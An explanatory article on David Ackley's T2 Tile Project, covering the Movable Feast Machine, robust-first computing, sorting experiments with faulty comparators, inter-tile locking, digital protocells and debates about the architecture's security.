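# The T2 Tile Project: David Ackley's work on indefinitely scalable hardware

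## What an indefinitely scalable computer must do

The T2 Tile Project is an attempt to build a computer from small identical units, called tiles, that exchange data only with their neighbors. An owner should be able to keep adding tiles as long as money and space allow, without reaching a limit set by the design. David Ackley, who leads the project, has been an emeritus professor at the University of New Mexico since August 2018. He worked on neural networks in the 1980s, co-authoring the 1985 paper on Boltzmann machines with Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, then on artificial life, and from 1995 on computer security with Stephanie Forrest. He and Forrest proposed making programs differ from one machine to the next so that a single attack would not work on them all. The idea was hard to promote at first because every variation they proposed sacrificed some efficiency, and the tile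 project is based on much the same trade-off.

Ackley set out to design a computer with no fixed size, unlike the computers engineers normally design. In *Pursue Robust Indefinite Scalability*, Ackley and Cannon (2011) called a design indefinitely scalable if it can "support open-ended computational growth without substantial re-engineering". A High Scalability blog post about the paper, *Pursue robust indefinite scalability with the Movable Feast Machine*, quotes their example of a design that fails: a program that sorts numbers inside the memory of a 32-bit machine can handle a few billion of them before somebody has to rewrite it.

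An indefinitely scalable computer must have no limit on its size built into its design, though its owner may still run out of floor space, power or cooling. Ackley (2016), in *Indefinite Scalability for Living Computation*, applies this rule strictly. He counts even the internet as only finitely scalable, although its newer addressing scheme, IPv6, has more than 10³⁸ addresses. The rule asks for more than engineers need, since nobody will ever build 10³⁸ tiles, but Ackley defends it as a discipline because internal limits tend to cause other problems long before anyone reaches them. For instance, a finite pool of unique names needs somebody to hand the names out, and it invites forgery.

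### Where ordinary computers stop scaling

An ordinary computer has a central processor (CPU) that carries out instructions one after another, a random-access memory (RAM) in which the processor can reach any location by its number, and a clock that keeps the parts in step. An indefinitely scalable computer has to do without most of this.

A shared clock fails because signals take time to travel. At three billion ticks a second, light covers about ten centimetres between ticks, so a large machine cannot have a clock that is both fast and shared. For the same reason, the parts of a machine of unlimited size cannot all start up or reset at the same moment. Numbered memory fails because an address of fixed width can identify only a limited number of locations. Ackley uses relative positions instead, so a program can refer to "two places to the left of here" in a machine of any size.

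RAM also depends on every location being about equally near. In physical space, only so much hardware fits within a given delay of any point, which rules out RAM, as well as tree-shaped and hypercube networks if their links must have a fixed delay. The machine must therefore use links between neighbours, with messages taking longer the farther they go. A central controller would not work, because its commands would arrive late and its capacity would not grow with the machine. Adding more processors around one shared memory only postpones the problem, because the work of keeping their views of that memory consistent increases with their number.

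Faults are the most fundamental problem. Suppose that a unit of hardware makes one undetected error in a million years. A machine of a million such units makes one a year, and a machine of a billion makes nearly three a day. If *p* is the error rate of a unit, *N* the number of units and *T* the running time, the expected number of errors is *pNT*. For a given running time, a designer who knows the maximum *N* in advance can always make *p* small enough to keep this number below one, but if *N* has no limit, no *p* above zero is small enough. Yet ordinary software is designed for hardware that either follows the rules of logic perfectly or halts, an arrangement Ackley calls hardware determinism.

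Ackley draws two principles from this. In best-effort computing, hardware and software are both designed to work correctly but neither is guaranteed to, so every layer has to cope with errors from the others. In robust-first computing, programmers put surviving faults ahead of efficiency and of correctness under ideal conditions.

In the abstract of a seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, Ackley argued that the assumptions of determinism, synchrony, central control and bounded size reinforce one another, which would make them hard to give up one at a time. The history of cellular automata partly supports him. A cellular automaton is a grid of sites, each with a state, and a rule that computes a site's next state from the states around it. It needs no CPU or RAM, but most versions update all sites at once, which still requires a clock. Theorists had answered that an automaton without a clock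 can always simulate one with a clock, but Ackley (2018) points out in *The Path to Best Effort* that those constructions work only on hardware that never errs.

### The Movable Feast Machine

The design that Ackley's group arrived at is the Movable Feast Machine, or MFM, which Ackley, Cannon and Williams (2013), in *A Movable Architecture for Robust Spatial Computing*, introduced as a kind of cellular automaton without a clock. Each site of a flat grid can hold one atom, a small bundle of bits of fixed size. Some of the bits give the atom's type. Ackley calls a type an element, and each element comes with a short program that determines what its atoms do. Every tile holds a patch of the grid and runs the same control program, which repeats one operation, the event:

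1. The control program picks a site in its patch at random. The sites around it form the event window.
2. If the window may affect sites that a neighbouring tile also keeps track of, the tile must first obtain a lock, in competition with that neighbour.
3. The control program reads the type of the atom at the centre and runs the program of that element, which may read and rewrite any site in the window.
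4. The tiles concerned bring their copies of the changed sites into agreement, and the next random pick follows.

An element's program cannot access anything outside the window. It can store information only in the atoms, and its surroundings may have changed by the next time it runs.

The window is a diamond containing all the sites within *R* steps of the centre, counting steps along rows and columns only. It has 2*R*² + 2*R* + 1 sites. For *R* = 1 this gives the five-site neighbourhood common in cellular automata, and for *R* = 4 it gives 41 sites. Ackley says a window holds thousands of bits, which over 41 sites means about fifty bits or more per atom. A conventional automaton stores its rule as a table with one line for every possible neighbourhood. Even with only 2,000 bits in the window, that table would need 2²⁰⁰⁰ lines, so the MFM uses programs instead.

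The simplest complete element in the 2016 paper is the Fork Bomb. Its program, in the group's language ulam, is a single assignment, `ew[1] = ew[0]`, which copies the atom at the centre of the window into site 1. A setting in the element's definition makes site 1 a randomly chosen neighbour in each event. Sooner or later, a Fork Bomb on the grid is picked at random for an event. If site 1 lies to the east in that event and holds an atom of another element, the event overwrites that atom with a second Fork Bomb. Either copy can then be picked, so both spread. The order of events and the direction of copying are random, but everything within an event is deterministic, as in any ordinary program. In a conventional automaton, the central site could have changed only itself.

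Left alone, Fork Bombs fill the grid, so a useful program needs some way to hold the number of its atoms steady. In the Demon Horde Sort, one of the first MFM programs, two elements called DReg (for Dynamic Regulator) and Res form a feedback system that keeps atoms called Sorters at a reasonable density. Emitters on the right edge release a stream of Datum atoms carrying random 32-bit numbers, and the Sorters move them left to absorbers. Each Sorter stores the last number it moved and shifts the next one down if it is larger or up if it is smaller, so large numbers drift to the bottom and small ones to the top. An event at a DReg atom goes through the same steps as an event at a Fork Bomb, but with a different program at step 3. The regulator works so slowly compared with the Sorters that a programmer can treat the number of Sorters as constant while working out how a Datum crosses the grid,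 and has to think about DReg only over long stretches of time.

The Demon Horde Sort never sorts perfectly. The width of the channel limits how finely it can separate the numbers, and because new numbers keep arriving, there is no final correct answer. But it recovers well, as it did in a 2013 demonstration after a simulated power failure blacked out two thirds of the grid. It also had a flaw that Ackley calls cancerous. The emitters and absorbers survived damage by growing up and down until they hit the edge of the grid, so on a machine with no edge, nothing would stop their growth.

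### Efficiency against robustness

Ackley (2013), in *Beyond efficiency*, argues that robustness needs redundancy, which programmers remove when they make a program efficient. He tested this by sorting shuffled decks of 52 cards with a faulty comparator that gave a random answer in 10% of comparisons. He compared quick sort and merge sort, the standard fast methods, with bubble sort, which passes through the list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. He scored each method by adding up every card's distance from its proper place and averaging the total over 1,000 decks. A perfect result scores zero, the worst possible result scores 1,352, and a shuffled deck scores about 900.

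Bubble sort won by a wide margin. Ackley published the result as a bar chart, but exact figures are available from a 2024 repeat of the test by the developer of *tensort*, a sorting library on Stackage. The average errors were 202 for quick sort, 201 for merge sort and 4 for bubble sort. Quick sort and merge sort are faster because they move cards a long way based on a few comparisons, whereas bubble sort moves a card one place at a time and will probably undo a wrong swap on a later pass.

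Ackley also tried keeping the fast methods and repeating each comparison. With six repeats and a vote, quick sort and merge sort became competitive, but he dismissed this as a "cheap hack" that works because the errors are independent. When he also made the comparator sticky, so that half the time it repeated its previous answer, bubble sort's error rose to nearly 90, while quick sort's passed 550 and merge sort's passed 650. Voting brought neither of them below 250. Calling voting a cheap hack seems a little unfair, since it is a form of redundancy too and still cut the errors considerably. But the results support his point that a remedy built for one kind of fault may do much less against another.

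A slow sorting method is not necessarily a robust one. Elmenreich, Ibounig and Fehérvári (2009), in *Robustness versus Performance in Sorting and Tournament Algorithms*, had already tested six sorting methods with noise added to the values before each comparison. Bubble sort was again more robust than merge sort or quick sort. Insertion sort, however, was both slow and inaccurate, because one wrong comparison could misplace many other items, and merge sort was the best compromise between effort and accuracy. A method can also be much more robust than quick sort without being as slow as bubble sort. On a list of 2,048 items, the developer of *tensort* measured an error of about 269,000 in 0.002 seconds for quick sort, and of 707 in 67 seconds for bubble sort. The most robust of his own methods, which has smaller sorting routines check one another, had an error of 1,824 in 0.25 seconds. It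 was still about a hundred times slower than quick sort, but that is a far smaller slowdown than the 2013 experiment suggests. With a sticky comparator and a deck of cards, the same method did less well, with an error of 292 against 97 for bubble sort.

How robust an algorithm seems also depends on how error is measured. Bubble sort does well on a score that adds up distances, but a deck with an error of 4 is still useless to someone who needs the exact order. In *Comparison Criticality in Sorting Algorithms*, Jones and Ackley (2014) ranked comparisons by the damage expected if they fail, and found that different reasonable measures of error can change which comparisons matter most. Jones (2018) built on this idea in *Criticality Assessments for Improving Algorithmic Robustness*, a dissertation that Ackley supervised. By shifting failures to places where they did less harm, Jones reduced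 the error of two matrix multiplication methods by 38% to 63%, with almost the same number of failures.

These results are not yet evidence about whole computers. In the card test only the comparator fails, while the loop counters, the memory and the program work flawlessly. Jones likewise assumes there are enough resources to protect any operation whose failure would end the program. On an ordinary processor, a corrupted loop counter can make bubble sort fail as badly as quick sort. The experiments make it plausible that redundancy inside software limits the damage from faults, but they don't show whether a machine can keep working when any part of it may fail. The MFM is Ackley's attempt to find out.

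### From simulation to tiles

By 2016 his group had several self-repairing programs, mostly in simulation. One was a toy data switch that grew from a single atom and had assembled itself after an average of 1,000 events per site. At 2,500 the group reset three of the four simulated tiles beneath it, and by 3,000 the switch had almost healed. But a simulator runs on an ordinary computer, with dependable hardware that an indefinitely scalable computer can't count on, and it contains only the faults that somebody thought to include. Ackley had helped to make a physical tile in 2009, but the software for running events came several years later, and nobody ever measured how well the tile ran it. In 2016 he hoped to load ulam programs into live tiles soon.

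*The Path to Best Effort*, from the year the T2 project began, gives the fullest account of Ackley's aims. It is speculative fiction, written as a history of computing from 2039, and Ackley invented everything in it dated 2019 or later. Its proposals are serious, though. Hardware should be as reliable as possible but free to fail; software should be as useful as possible and hide those failures where it can; and security should follow from robustness instead of a perfect barrier. The T2 tile has a small part in the story. It reaches a fictional 6.5 events per site per second and is the baseline for later tiles that run at 400, which suggests that Ackley thought of it more as a first benchmark than as a product. A year later, *Building a survivable protocell for a corrosive digital environment* (Ackley, 2019) gave the larger goal as "much larger and safer manufactured computers".

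Critics of the MFM had already objected that the hardware would cost too much for the computing it delivered, according to High Scalability. *Practical Steps Toward Indefinite Scalability* (2020), which has a similar aim, argues that artificial life research will have to scale up on existing parallel and distributed machines until computing technology changes fundamentally.

The technology writer Mark Hurst had a different worry, that large companies could take control of the technology. In *Why we might transform computers into “tiles”*, written after he had interviewed Ackley for his radio show, Hurst (2021) liked the idea of giving ordinary people a system that keeps running when one of its boxes dies, as data centres already have. But he recalled that the early web was decentralised too, and a few large companies ended up controlling it. Ackley's requirements don't prevent this, because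 they forbid a central controller inside the machine but leave open who owns the tiles. Hurst thought the danger would grow with the project's success, because Big Tech might take it over or, more likely, copy the design and dare Ackley to pay for lawyers.

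## Designing, building and connecting the tiles

### The Illuminato X Machina

In 2009, Ackley helped make a physical tile called the Illuminato X Machina, an open-source circuit board, with the hobby-electronics company Liquidware and a group called Illuminato Labs. In the blog post *Introducing the Illuminato X Machina* (2009), one of the builders recalls sketching the requirements with Ackley on scrap paper at the Santa Fe Institute. The boards had to connect in any arrangement, pass new code to one another and scale without limit. They also had to be easy to program for people used to the Arduino, a popular hobbyist board. The first version took about six months.

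Each board had a 72 MHz ARM processor and 56 input and output pins. Engadget's *Liquidware announces modular, scalable Arm-based motherboards* gives 14 pins on each of the four sides. In an Arduino forum thread, *Illuminato X Machina*, a builder gave the memory as 512K of flash storage and 32K of RAM. OSNews' *Hardware hackers create a modular motherboard* gives different memory figures, but the builder is the better source. Engadget describes the board as a "4-inch square", while OSNews gives two inches by two. The sizes would agree if Engadget's writer meant four square inches.

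The same builder said that Ackley put a lot of thought into the connectors. Two boards needed only half of a connector to communicate, and they detected their orientation, so an owner could attach a board either way up. Ackley also wrote a bootloader, a small program that loads other programs, which let each board reprogram its neighbors. New code could then spread through the grid without the owner reprogramming each board individually, but a faulty or hostile board could also overwrite the others.

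Power was a more immediate problem. A board could draw power through any of its edges and pass it on. When a reader asked how many boards deep the grid could go, the builder said that he had tested about three by three on USB power, and that a colleague was designing a power board for about 15 by 15, before the centre "starts to fade". The limit arises because the current used by a grid of *n* by *n* boards grows with *n*², but if the grid is fed from the outside, the number of places where current can enter grows only with *n*. The voltage lost on the way to the centre grows roughly with *n*², so it would be about 25 times as large in a 15 by 15 grid as in a three by three one. An owner who wants to keep adding boards has to bring power into the middle of the grid as well.

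Ackley explained in his retirement talk why he did not build in three dimensions: "I need to actually preserve one dimension to build the thing and fix it". A commenter quotes the talk in a Hacker News thread started by eyvindn (2020), *Growing Neural Cellular Automata*. Ackley thought a fixed number of layers might work, since the machine could still grow without limit in the other two directions. One of the Illuminato builders used right-angled connectors to join six boards into a cube, which had no free edge for a seventh.

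Limited memory may have been one reason Ackley later replaced the Illuminato boards, though the launch posts predate the change and do not explain it. Forum users discussing the later T2 tile mention 96 bits per atom and a grid of 60 by 40 sites. The atoms alone would take up 28,800 bytes, nearly all of an Illuminato board's RAM, leaving little room for data about its neighbours or the event in progress. The board could have run a smaller patch, but this would have had drawbacks where neighbouring patches share a border.

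The board's builders also had a different purpose, which was to let hobbyists and students try parallel computing without buying a $20,000 cluster. They sold it before there was much for it to do. One forum member asked what anybody would use it for, and suspected that most buyers would end up with an expensive grid of lights. Others pointed to XMOS, a company whose processors already had built-in communication links. Still, the board was not a bad first tile. Gizmodo's *What Is This?* noted that one cell could fail and leave the rest working, which was the feature that mattered most to Ackley.

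### What is known about the T2 tile

The T2 tile is the successor to the Illuminato board, but far fewer of its specifications have been published. Hurst described the tiles in 2021 as flat little boxes with connectors on all four sides. Neither he nor the users who discussed the tile on forums named its processor or gave its memory, display, supply voltage or power consumption. An ARM processor running Linux would be consistent with the software releases from Ackley's group, but the group did not identify a chip in its release notes. In August 2017 it released its ulam software for 32-bit ARM processors as well as for ordinary PCs, and that October it listed development towards hardware tiles among the changes in a new version.

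A tile with connectors on four sides can have more than four neighbours. In a square grid, a tile shares an edge with four others and meets four more at its corners. If the owner shifts every second row by half a tile, like bricks in a wall, each tile has six neighbours and shares an edge with all of them. Hurst's description fits both layouts. The brick layout makes coordination easier because only three tiles meet at any point, so an event window can extend into at most two neighbours, compared with three in the square layout.

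The best figures for the tile's performance come from *A pretty radical take on the future of programming*, an undated discussion in the Future of Coding community in which Ackley took part. A commenter who hoped to match the T2 with cheap development boards gave its grid as 60 by 40 sites and its speed as 20 updates per second for each atom. That makes 48,000 events a second on one tile, or one every 21 microseconds if the tile runs them one at a time. Ackley's speculative history of 2018 put the T2 at 6.5 events per site per second, about a third of the commenter's figure, but neither number is a published measurement. The commenter also set a target of five cents' worth of parts per atom, or $120 per tile.

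### Events at the border

Two tiles that worked on the same sites at the same time could damage each other's results, even if both followed their programs perfectly. In the Demon Horde Sort, for example, a Datum close to a border may have a Sorter within reach on each side. If both Sorters have an event at once, each may move the Datum to a different place, leaving two copies of the number. Two events might also move different atoms into the same empty site, and one atom would disappear.

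To prevent this, a tile must obtain a lock before such an event. While the tile holds the lock, its neighbour starts no event that could interfere, and the tile releases the lock only after sending its changes to the neighbour. A tile that fails to get a lock can drop the event and pick another site, because no MFM program may depend on a particular event happening at a particular moment. But atoms near a busy border would then get fewer turns than atoms in the middle of a tile.

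Ackley explained in the Future of Coding discussion that T2 tiles are designed to connect their grids only if they have the same laws of physics installed. If an atom crossed into a tile without the matching element, that tile would have no program to run for it. The rule also means that a Fork Bomb can't arrive from a neighboring tile unless it was already possible in the receiving tile.

The share of events that need a lock depends on the size of the patch. With a window of radius 4, an event can reach into the next tile if its centre is within four sites of the border. A 60 by 40 grid has 2,400 sites, and the interior is 52 by 32, or 1,664 sites, so about 31% of events have windows that cross the border.

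But more events than that need a lock. Two windows of radius 4 overlap whenever their centres are eight steps apart or less. For example, the window of an event centred six sites inside a tile stops two sites short of the border, but a window centred on the neighbour's outermost row extends four sites into the tile, so the two overlap. Only events more than eight sites from every border are safe without a lock, and the interior where they can occur measures 44 by 24 sites.

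The commenter did not say whether the 60 by 40 sites include the tile's copies of its neighbours' sites. If they do, and the copies form a rim four sites wide, the tile runs events on 52 by 32 sites of its own. The shares for a tile with neighbours on every side are then as follows.

| Meaning of "60 by 40" | Sites where the tile runs events | Window crosses the border | Event needs a lock |
|---|---|---|---|
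| Own sites only | 2,400 | 736 (31%) | 1,344 (56%) |
| Own sites and a rim of copies | 1,664 | 608 (37%) | 1,088 (65%) |

Either way, more than half of all events need a lock agreed with a neighbouring tile. At 20 updates a second, a tile would need 22,000 to 27,000 of these locks every second while also answering its neighbours' requests, so the links between tiles matter at least as much as the speed of the processor. Doubling the patch's length and width would cut the share of events that need a lock from 56% to 31%, but a failing tile would then lose four times as many atoms. An Illuminato board that gave half its RAM to atoms could hold a smaller patch of about 36 by 36 sites, and 69% of its events would need locks.

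### When a neighbour disappears

If somebody unplugs a tile, its atoms are lost and its neighbours have to treat the shared border as the edge of the grid. Hurst reported that tiles can join or leave while the system carries on "gracefully". He did not describe the difficult case, in which an event is in progress when a tile joins or leaves.

A tile might stop working while it holds a lock. If its neighbour waited for the lock indefinitely, the fault would spread along the border and perhaps through the grid, so the neighbour has to stop waiting after some time. But it can't distinguish a failed tile from a slow one, and if it stops waiting too early, both tiles may change the same sites. A tile might also fail halfway through sending its changes, which could leave an atom that was crossing the border on both sides or on neither. Better protocols make this rarer, but none can rule it out,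 because two parties communicating over an unreliable link can never both be certain that the last message arrived.

Programs in best-effort computing have to handle errors such as a duplicated or missing atom, which an engineer would regard as corrupted memory on an ordinary computer. Ackley and colleagues argued in 2013 that robustness has to "climb the computational stack" towards the user, and the border between two tiles shows why. The hardware can make a bad update unlikely, and a regulator such as DReg can absorb those that still happen, but a program that relied on exactly one copy of an important atom could still fail.

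### A virtual machine on ordinary processors

A hardware designer interested in cellular automata admired the project and wanted to continue it at the level of the circuits, but he raised two objections on his blog in 2019. The first, in *Dave Ackley’s T2-Tile Project, First Thoughts* (2019), is that the atoms run inside a virtual machine, a program that imitates the MFM on a conventional processor. Ackley was therefore building on the architecture he wanted to leave behind.

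The designer had moved projects from virtual systems to real circuits before, and he knew that a virtual machine can take shortcuts. A DReg atom can read the sites around it because all the sites are in the same RAM. If every site were separate hardware, it would have to request that data from its neighbours, and Ackley's programs contain no instructions for doing so. All the atoms also share one code library, whereas separate sites would each need their own copy.

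He is right about the inside of a tile, but less so about the machine as a whole. Tiles share no RAM, so they have to coordinate at their borders by using locks and exchanging changed sites. Ackley's requirements also concern what happens as the machine grows, so a tile may contain a processor, a clock and addressed memory as long as their size stays fixed and nothing outside the tile depends on them. Putting many sites on one tile also reduces the coordination needed between pieces of hardware. If every site had its own hardware, every event would have to coordinate with the 40 other sites in its window, and none of the 144 other sites within eight steps could run an event at the same time. On a T2 tile, more than a third of events need no coordination with another tile.

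The objection is stronger for faults. An error in a tile's control program or operating system can affect every atom on the tile at once, however carefully the elements are written. The machine can survive the loss of a whole tile if its programs spread their work over several, but inside each tile those programs still depend on deterministic hardware. T2 tiles can therefore test robustness against tile and link failures much better than against processor faults.

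Ackley partly addressed this in the Future of Coding discussion, where he said he expects the laws of physics to change slowly and, in a mature system, would have them "burned in hardware" and heavily optimised. The T2 tile leaves them changeable because it is a research machine. This is reasonable, since nobody would want to make a chip for elements that still change every few months. But it postpones the designer's question of whether the MFM can run on circuits that share no memory, and such circuits might need different elements.

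The answer also matters because of power use. A second post, *The T2-Tile Project, Publications, Race Conditions, and Breaking Symmetry in Asynchronous Arrays* (2019), points out that modern circuits use power mainly when they switch, so a fast clock that never stops uses a lot of power. It cites maximum currents of 18 to 40 amps for one family of Intel processors. It proposes giving each cell its own small oscillator, which runs only when a neighbour wakes the cell and stops when the work is done. A tile with a conventional processor that is always running events loses most of that saving.

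### Races between neighbours

His other objection, also in the second post, concerns neighbouring cells that try to communicate at the same time. Something has to decide which goes first, or both may lock up. A simulator can settle this easily because it has access to both requests. Theorists have designed circuits for cellular automata that work whatever the delays, but the designer doubted that these would help in practice, because digital electronics starts to behave like analogue at the timescale of such a race.

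A circuit that has to decide which of two signals came first can remain undecided for a time if they arrive almost together, an effect engineers call metastability. The probability that it is still undecided falls roughly exponentially with time but never reaches zero. This is less of a problem on the T2 tile than it would be in the designer's own array, because commercial processors normally let an incoming signal settle before software reads it. The tiles mostly have to deal with two requests that cross in transit, and a fixed rule about which tile yields is enough for that.

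The designer thought the whole array needed a hierarchy of this kind. He proposed either preferred directions, so that one side always goes first, or a "breathing mode", in which all communication flows one way for a time and then the other. The breathing mode looks hard to reconcile with indefinite scalability, because reversing the flow everywhere at once would require a shared clock. Preferred directions fit better, because each pair of tiles can resolve its own ties without information from other tiles. However, they depend on each tile's orientation, which the software on the Illuminato boards would have had to work out first because the connectors were reversible.

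Tiles can still deadlock even with a fixed order between pairs. Near a corner, an event may need locks from two or three neighbours, so several tiles could each hold one lock while waiting for the next. A tile can break the deadlock by releasing all its locks when it can't get the full set. But the *pNT* problem applies to over 20,000 agreements per tile every second, so careful locking only reduces errors, and programs must still be robust enough to survive the rest.

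### From weekly videos to seven tiles

Ackley has documented the construction mainly in a weekly video series called the T2sday Updates, a pun on the day they come out. The series was under way by 25 November 2018 and, according to the project's website, had entered its second year by 18 October 2019. A commenter in the February 2020 Hacker News thread reported that a new update still came out every Tuesday. The hardware designer wrote at the end of November 2018 that Ackley had started building hardware.

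The written accounts from these years give no dates for the first finished board or the first working link, and they do not describe any tile fault from symptom to repair. The Future of Coding commenter who wanted to match the T2 with ready-made boards hoped to avoid half a year of designing and assembling circuit boards, which suggests how slow the work could be. The only breakdown with firm dates was an outage of the website for Ackley's robust computing project, which was offline from August 2020 until 28 November.

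By 16 September 2021, when Hurst published his article, Ackley had several working prototypes. A picture from one of the project's videos showed seven tiles running, the largest grid in any of these accounts. At 60 by 40 sites each, they would have held at most 16,800 atoms. In either the square or the brick layout, at most one of seven tiles can have neighbours on every side. Seven tiles were enough to try out locks, borders and the removal of a tile, but too few to reveal much about problems in the middle of a large grid, such as the fading power supply that the Illuminato's builders expected at 15 by 15.

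## Running programs on the tiles and testing their robustness

To run a program on the tiles, someone must write its elements, install them on every tile and place the first atoms on the grid. After that, the program advances only through the atoms' own events. A commenter in *A pretty radical take on the future of programming* compared placing the atoms to writing glue code, which joins ready-made parts into a program.

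### Writing and installing elements

Programmers write elements in ulam, the language used for the Fork Bomb, or in SPLAT (Spatial Programming Language, ASCII Text). SPLAT extends ulam by letting the programmer draw a small pattern of sites in typed characters, followed by the pattern that replaces it. A rule for an atom that drifts to the right could show the atom with an empty site to its right, and then the same two sites swapped. This notation suits rules about shapes, such as how a membrane closes a gap.

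Ackley's *Repository for programming language SPLAT* explains how to build and run a demo called Fork Bomb. The user downloads and builds the MFM software, then runs mfzmake to generate a cryptographic key in their own name. The required packages include a library for RSA, a widely used public-key system. The user then builds the ulam compiler and SPLAT, and compiles the demo. The simulator should then open, and the user can place a red atom "to destroy the world". Andrew Walpole, who follows the project, has written a simulator for web browsers and hoped to let visitors write elements and add them to a running grid.

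On the tiles, the elements become part of the laws of physics. Ackley said in the Future of Coding discussion that the T2 tile uses conventional cryptography to protect updates to these laws as well as it can. He did not explain the procedure, but the RSA keys suggest digital signatures. The programmer would sign a set of elements with a private key, and each tile would use the matching public key to check that nobody had altered the set. A valid signature would show where the elements came from, but not whether they are safe.

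An update can't reach every tile of a large machine at once. Because tiles with different laws don't connect their grids, the machine splits along the boundary between updated and outdated tiles until the update has spread. A program that extends across the boundary has to survive the split. Ackley calls such updates "magic" and wants them to become increasingly rare. Programmers would then get new behaviour by combining existing elements into what he calls molecules or constellations.

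Ackley also keeps a repository of demos for a matrix of T2 tiles, *These Are Not The Demos You Are Looking For*. He describes it as messy, haphazard and permanently unfinished, and directs beginners elsewhere. He was therefore developing programs for the hardware as well as the simulator. However, the programs with the best-documented results were written before any sizeable grid of tiles existed.

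### Digital protocells

The main line of programs began with digital protocells, which Ackley hopes will become the building blocks of larger programs. A protocell has to hold together even though no single event can reach all of it. The event window is a diamond of radius 4, so one event can carry information at most eight sites. A signal therefore needs at least five events, in the right order, to cross a cell 40 sites wide. If one side starts moving before the signal reaches the other, the cell may tear.

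*Digital protocells with dynamic size, position, and topology* (Ackley, 2018) presents a cell called C211 that deals with this in two ways. Its interior, the cytoplasm, consists of loosely scattered atoms that coordinate by gossiping, in which each atom passes information to nearby atoms until it has spread through the cell. The surrounding membrane has two different layers, and its atoms store no information about what they are doing. They respond only to the arrangement of atoms around them, so an atom that replaces a lost one needs no record of what the lost atom was doing.

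The membrane partly protects its contents from the surroundings while adapting to movements inside. C211 could also split in two or fuse with another cell, and Ackley needed very little SPLAT code for either. He left dozens of bits in each cytoplasm atom free for later programs to use.

The C212 protocell, which Ackley shows on his website, belongs to the same series of 2018 prototypes. He was developing membranes that would let cells grow, move, split and fuse, and his longer-term aim was "digital multicellular organisms". C211 and C212 almost certainly ran in simulation, since Ackley was only starting to build the T2 hardware in late 2018.

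A year later, Ackley tested a new version, C214, in a deliberately destructive environment. He had improved the membrane's self-repair, added several layers of active defence and replaced the loose cytoplasm with a grid-based one. The membrane's median survival time was more than ten times that of C211. He probably ran this test in simulation too, where a researcher can control the damage precisely.

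It is the clearest measured gain in robustness in this line of programs, although Ackley designed both the cell and the threats. He also changed the repair mechanisms and the defences together, so the overall figure doesn't separate their contributions.

Even a tenfold gain doesn't make a cell dependable over long periods. Suppose a membrane is equally likely to fail at any moment, whatever its age. Its chance of surviving for a time *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*m*), where *m* is the median survival time. Over a period equal to C211's median, half of the C211 membranes would fail, compared with about 7% of C214 membranes if their median is exactly ten times as long. Over ten such periods, half of the C214 membranes would fail. A program that has to run indefinitely therefore needs a way to replace dead cells.

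### The self-replicating cell

Splitting alone doesn't solve this, because it divides one cell's material between two smaller cells. A replicator has to build a second complete cell, and a programmable one also has to copy the instructions it carries. The Fork Bomb replicates in a single event because its element's program does all the copying, but it can't carry any other program. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out a more general design, in which one mechanism builds whatever a stored description specifies and another copies the description for the offspring.

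This is difficult on the MFM because copying anything larger than a window takes many events, which happen in random order. The parent has to find or clear enough space, keep other atoms from damaging the unfinished copy, and avoid releasing it too early. An error in the instructions can pass to all of a cell's descendants, while an error in the membrane may harm only that cell.

Ackley showed a self-replicating cell in one of his weekly videos. He then presented "A Robust Programmable Replicator for an Indefinitely Scalable Machine" online at the artificial life conference ALIFE (2023). According to the title, the replicator is both programmable and robust, which goes well beyond copying a fixed pattern. *Trust, but Verify* (Moreno, Rodriguez Papa and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper as an example of work aimed at custom experimental hardware. This links the replicator to the tiles but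 doesn't establish that it replicated on them, since Ackley could develop a program for the tiles in the simulator.

A population of replicators will eventually die out, even if the first copy succeeds, unless *nq* is at least one, where *n* is the average number of copies a cell completes before it dies and *q* is the fraction of those copies that work. Both *n* and *q* fall as faults become more common, so a replicator that works well on a grid with few faults could die out at a somewhat higher fault rate.

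### Random faults and deliberate attacks

Ackley also expects robust-first computing to improve security. In his 2016 paper, he called determinism a "perpetual computer security nightmare" because it makes machines completely predictable to attackers and encourages programmers to write efficient but fragile code. This continues his earlier work on making machines differ from one another. In 2003, he and his colleagues published a way of randomising a machine's instruction set so that code injected by an attacker would not run as intended.

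Several programmers in the Future of Coding discussion were unconvinced. One pointed out that surviving random errors is different from resisting a motivated attacker who knows the system in detail. Such an attacker might combine many small errors, each harmless alone, into a serious one. The programmer thought preventing this required the kind of mathematics used in cryptography.

If a program keeps three copies of a bit, each with an independent one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a majority vote fails about three times in a million. But an attacker who can change any two copies can make the vote fail every time.

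The same programmer worried that hostile atoms could enter from a neighbouring machine. An owner could prevent this by controlling which types of atom may exist, but the control would have to come from outside the grid, which he thought broke the separation between the system's layers. Another participant replied that having to defend every part actively might produce a safer system than trusting a boundary that turns out to have holes. But he added that programmers might then have to write new defences for every project instead of reusing components that had proved reliable over time.

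Ackley answered that his approach can't offer traditional proofs of security, because those proofs assume deterministic execution and fail as soon as that assumption is violated. He reasons statistically instead. He also agreed with a comparison to the computers that aimed naval guns, which had to keep working while the enemy was blowing holes in the ship. He described the project as an attempt to bring the principles of such real-time control systems to programmable ones.

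The more important part of his answer was to limit where programmability is allowed. On an ordinary computer, an attacker who gets the processor to run injected code can often make it do almost anything. On a tile, an atom's bits select an installed element and store its data, but they can't add a new element. People can still build a universal computer out of atoms, but each of its parts can act only as the "vetted" laws of physics permit. The same-laws rule extends this protection to atoms that arrive from a neighbouring tile.

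I think this defends well against ordinary code injection, but less well against attacks that use the installed elements. A regulator, for example, needs some way to remove surplus atoms. An attacker who could gather many regulators around somebody's protocell might destroy it without breaking the laws. Whoever vets the elements would have to consider every arrangement an attacker could make, including ones that would never arise in normal use. If the elements allow universal computation, no general procedure can predict what every arrangement will eventually do.

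The programmers also discussed one of Ackley's videos, in which a faster-copying defender defeats a Fork Bomb. One asked how anyone could guarantee that the defender would be faster. Vetting could help, because the designers choose the elements and can measure how fast each one spreads. But a small speed advantage would not be enough. Suppose an attack has spread to a radius *r* when a defender starts from its centre and spreads 10% faster. The defender will reach the attack's edge only at radius 11*r*, when the attack covers 121 times as much area. The defender must also stop copying itself afterwards, or it will act as a Fork Bomb too.

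Ackley did not say how a tile checks that its neighbour has the same laws. If the neighbour only reports an identifying number, a hostile tile could report the right number while running different laws, and then send atoms that no legitimate event would have produced. A stronger check might prove that the neighbour holds the right files, but not that it runs them. The rule seems better suited to preventing accidental mismatches than to keeping out hostile tiles.

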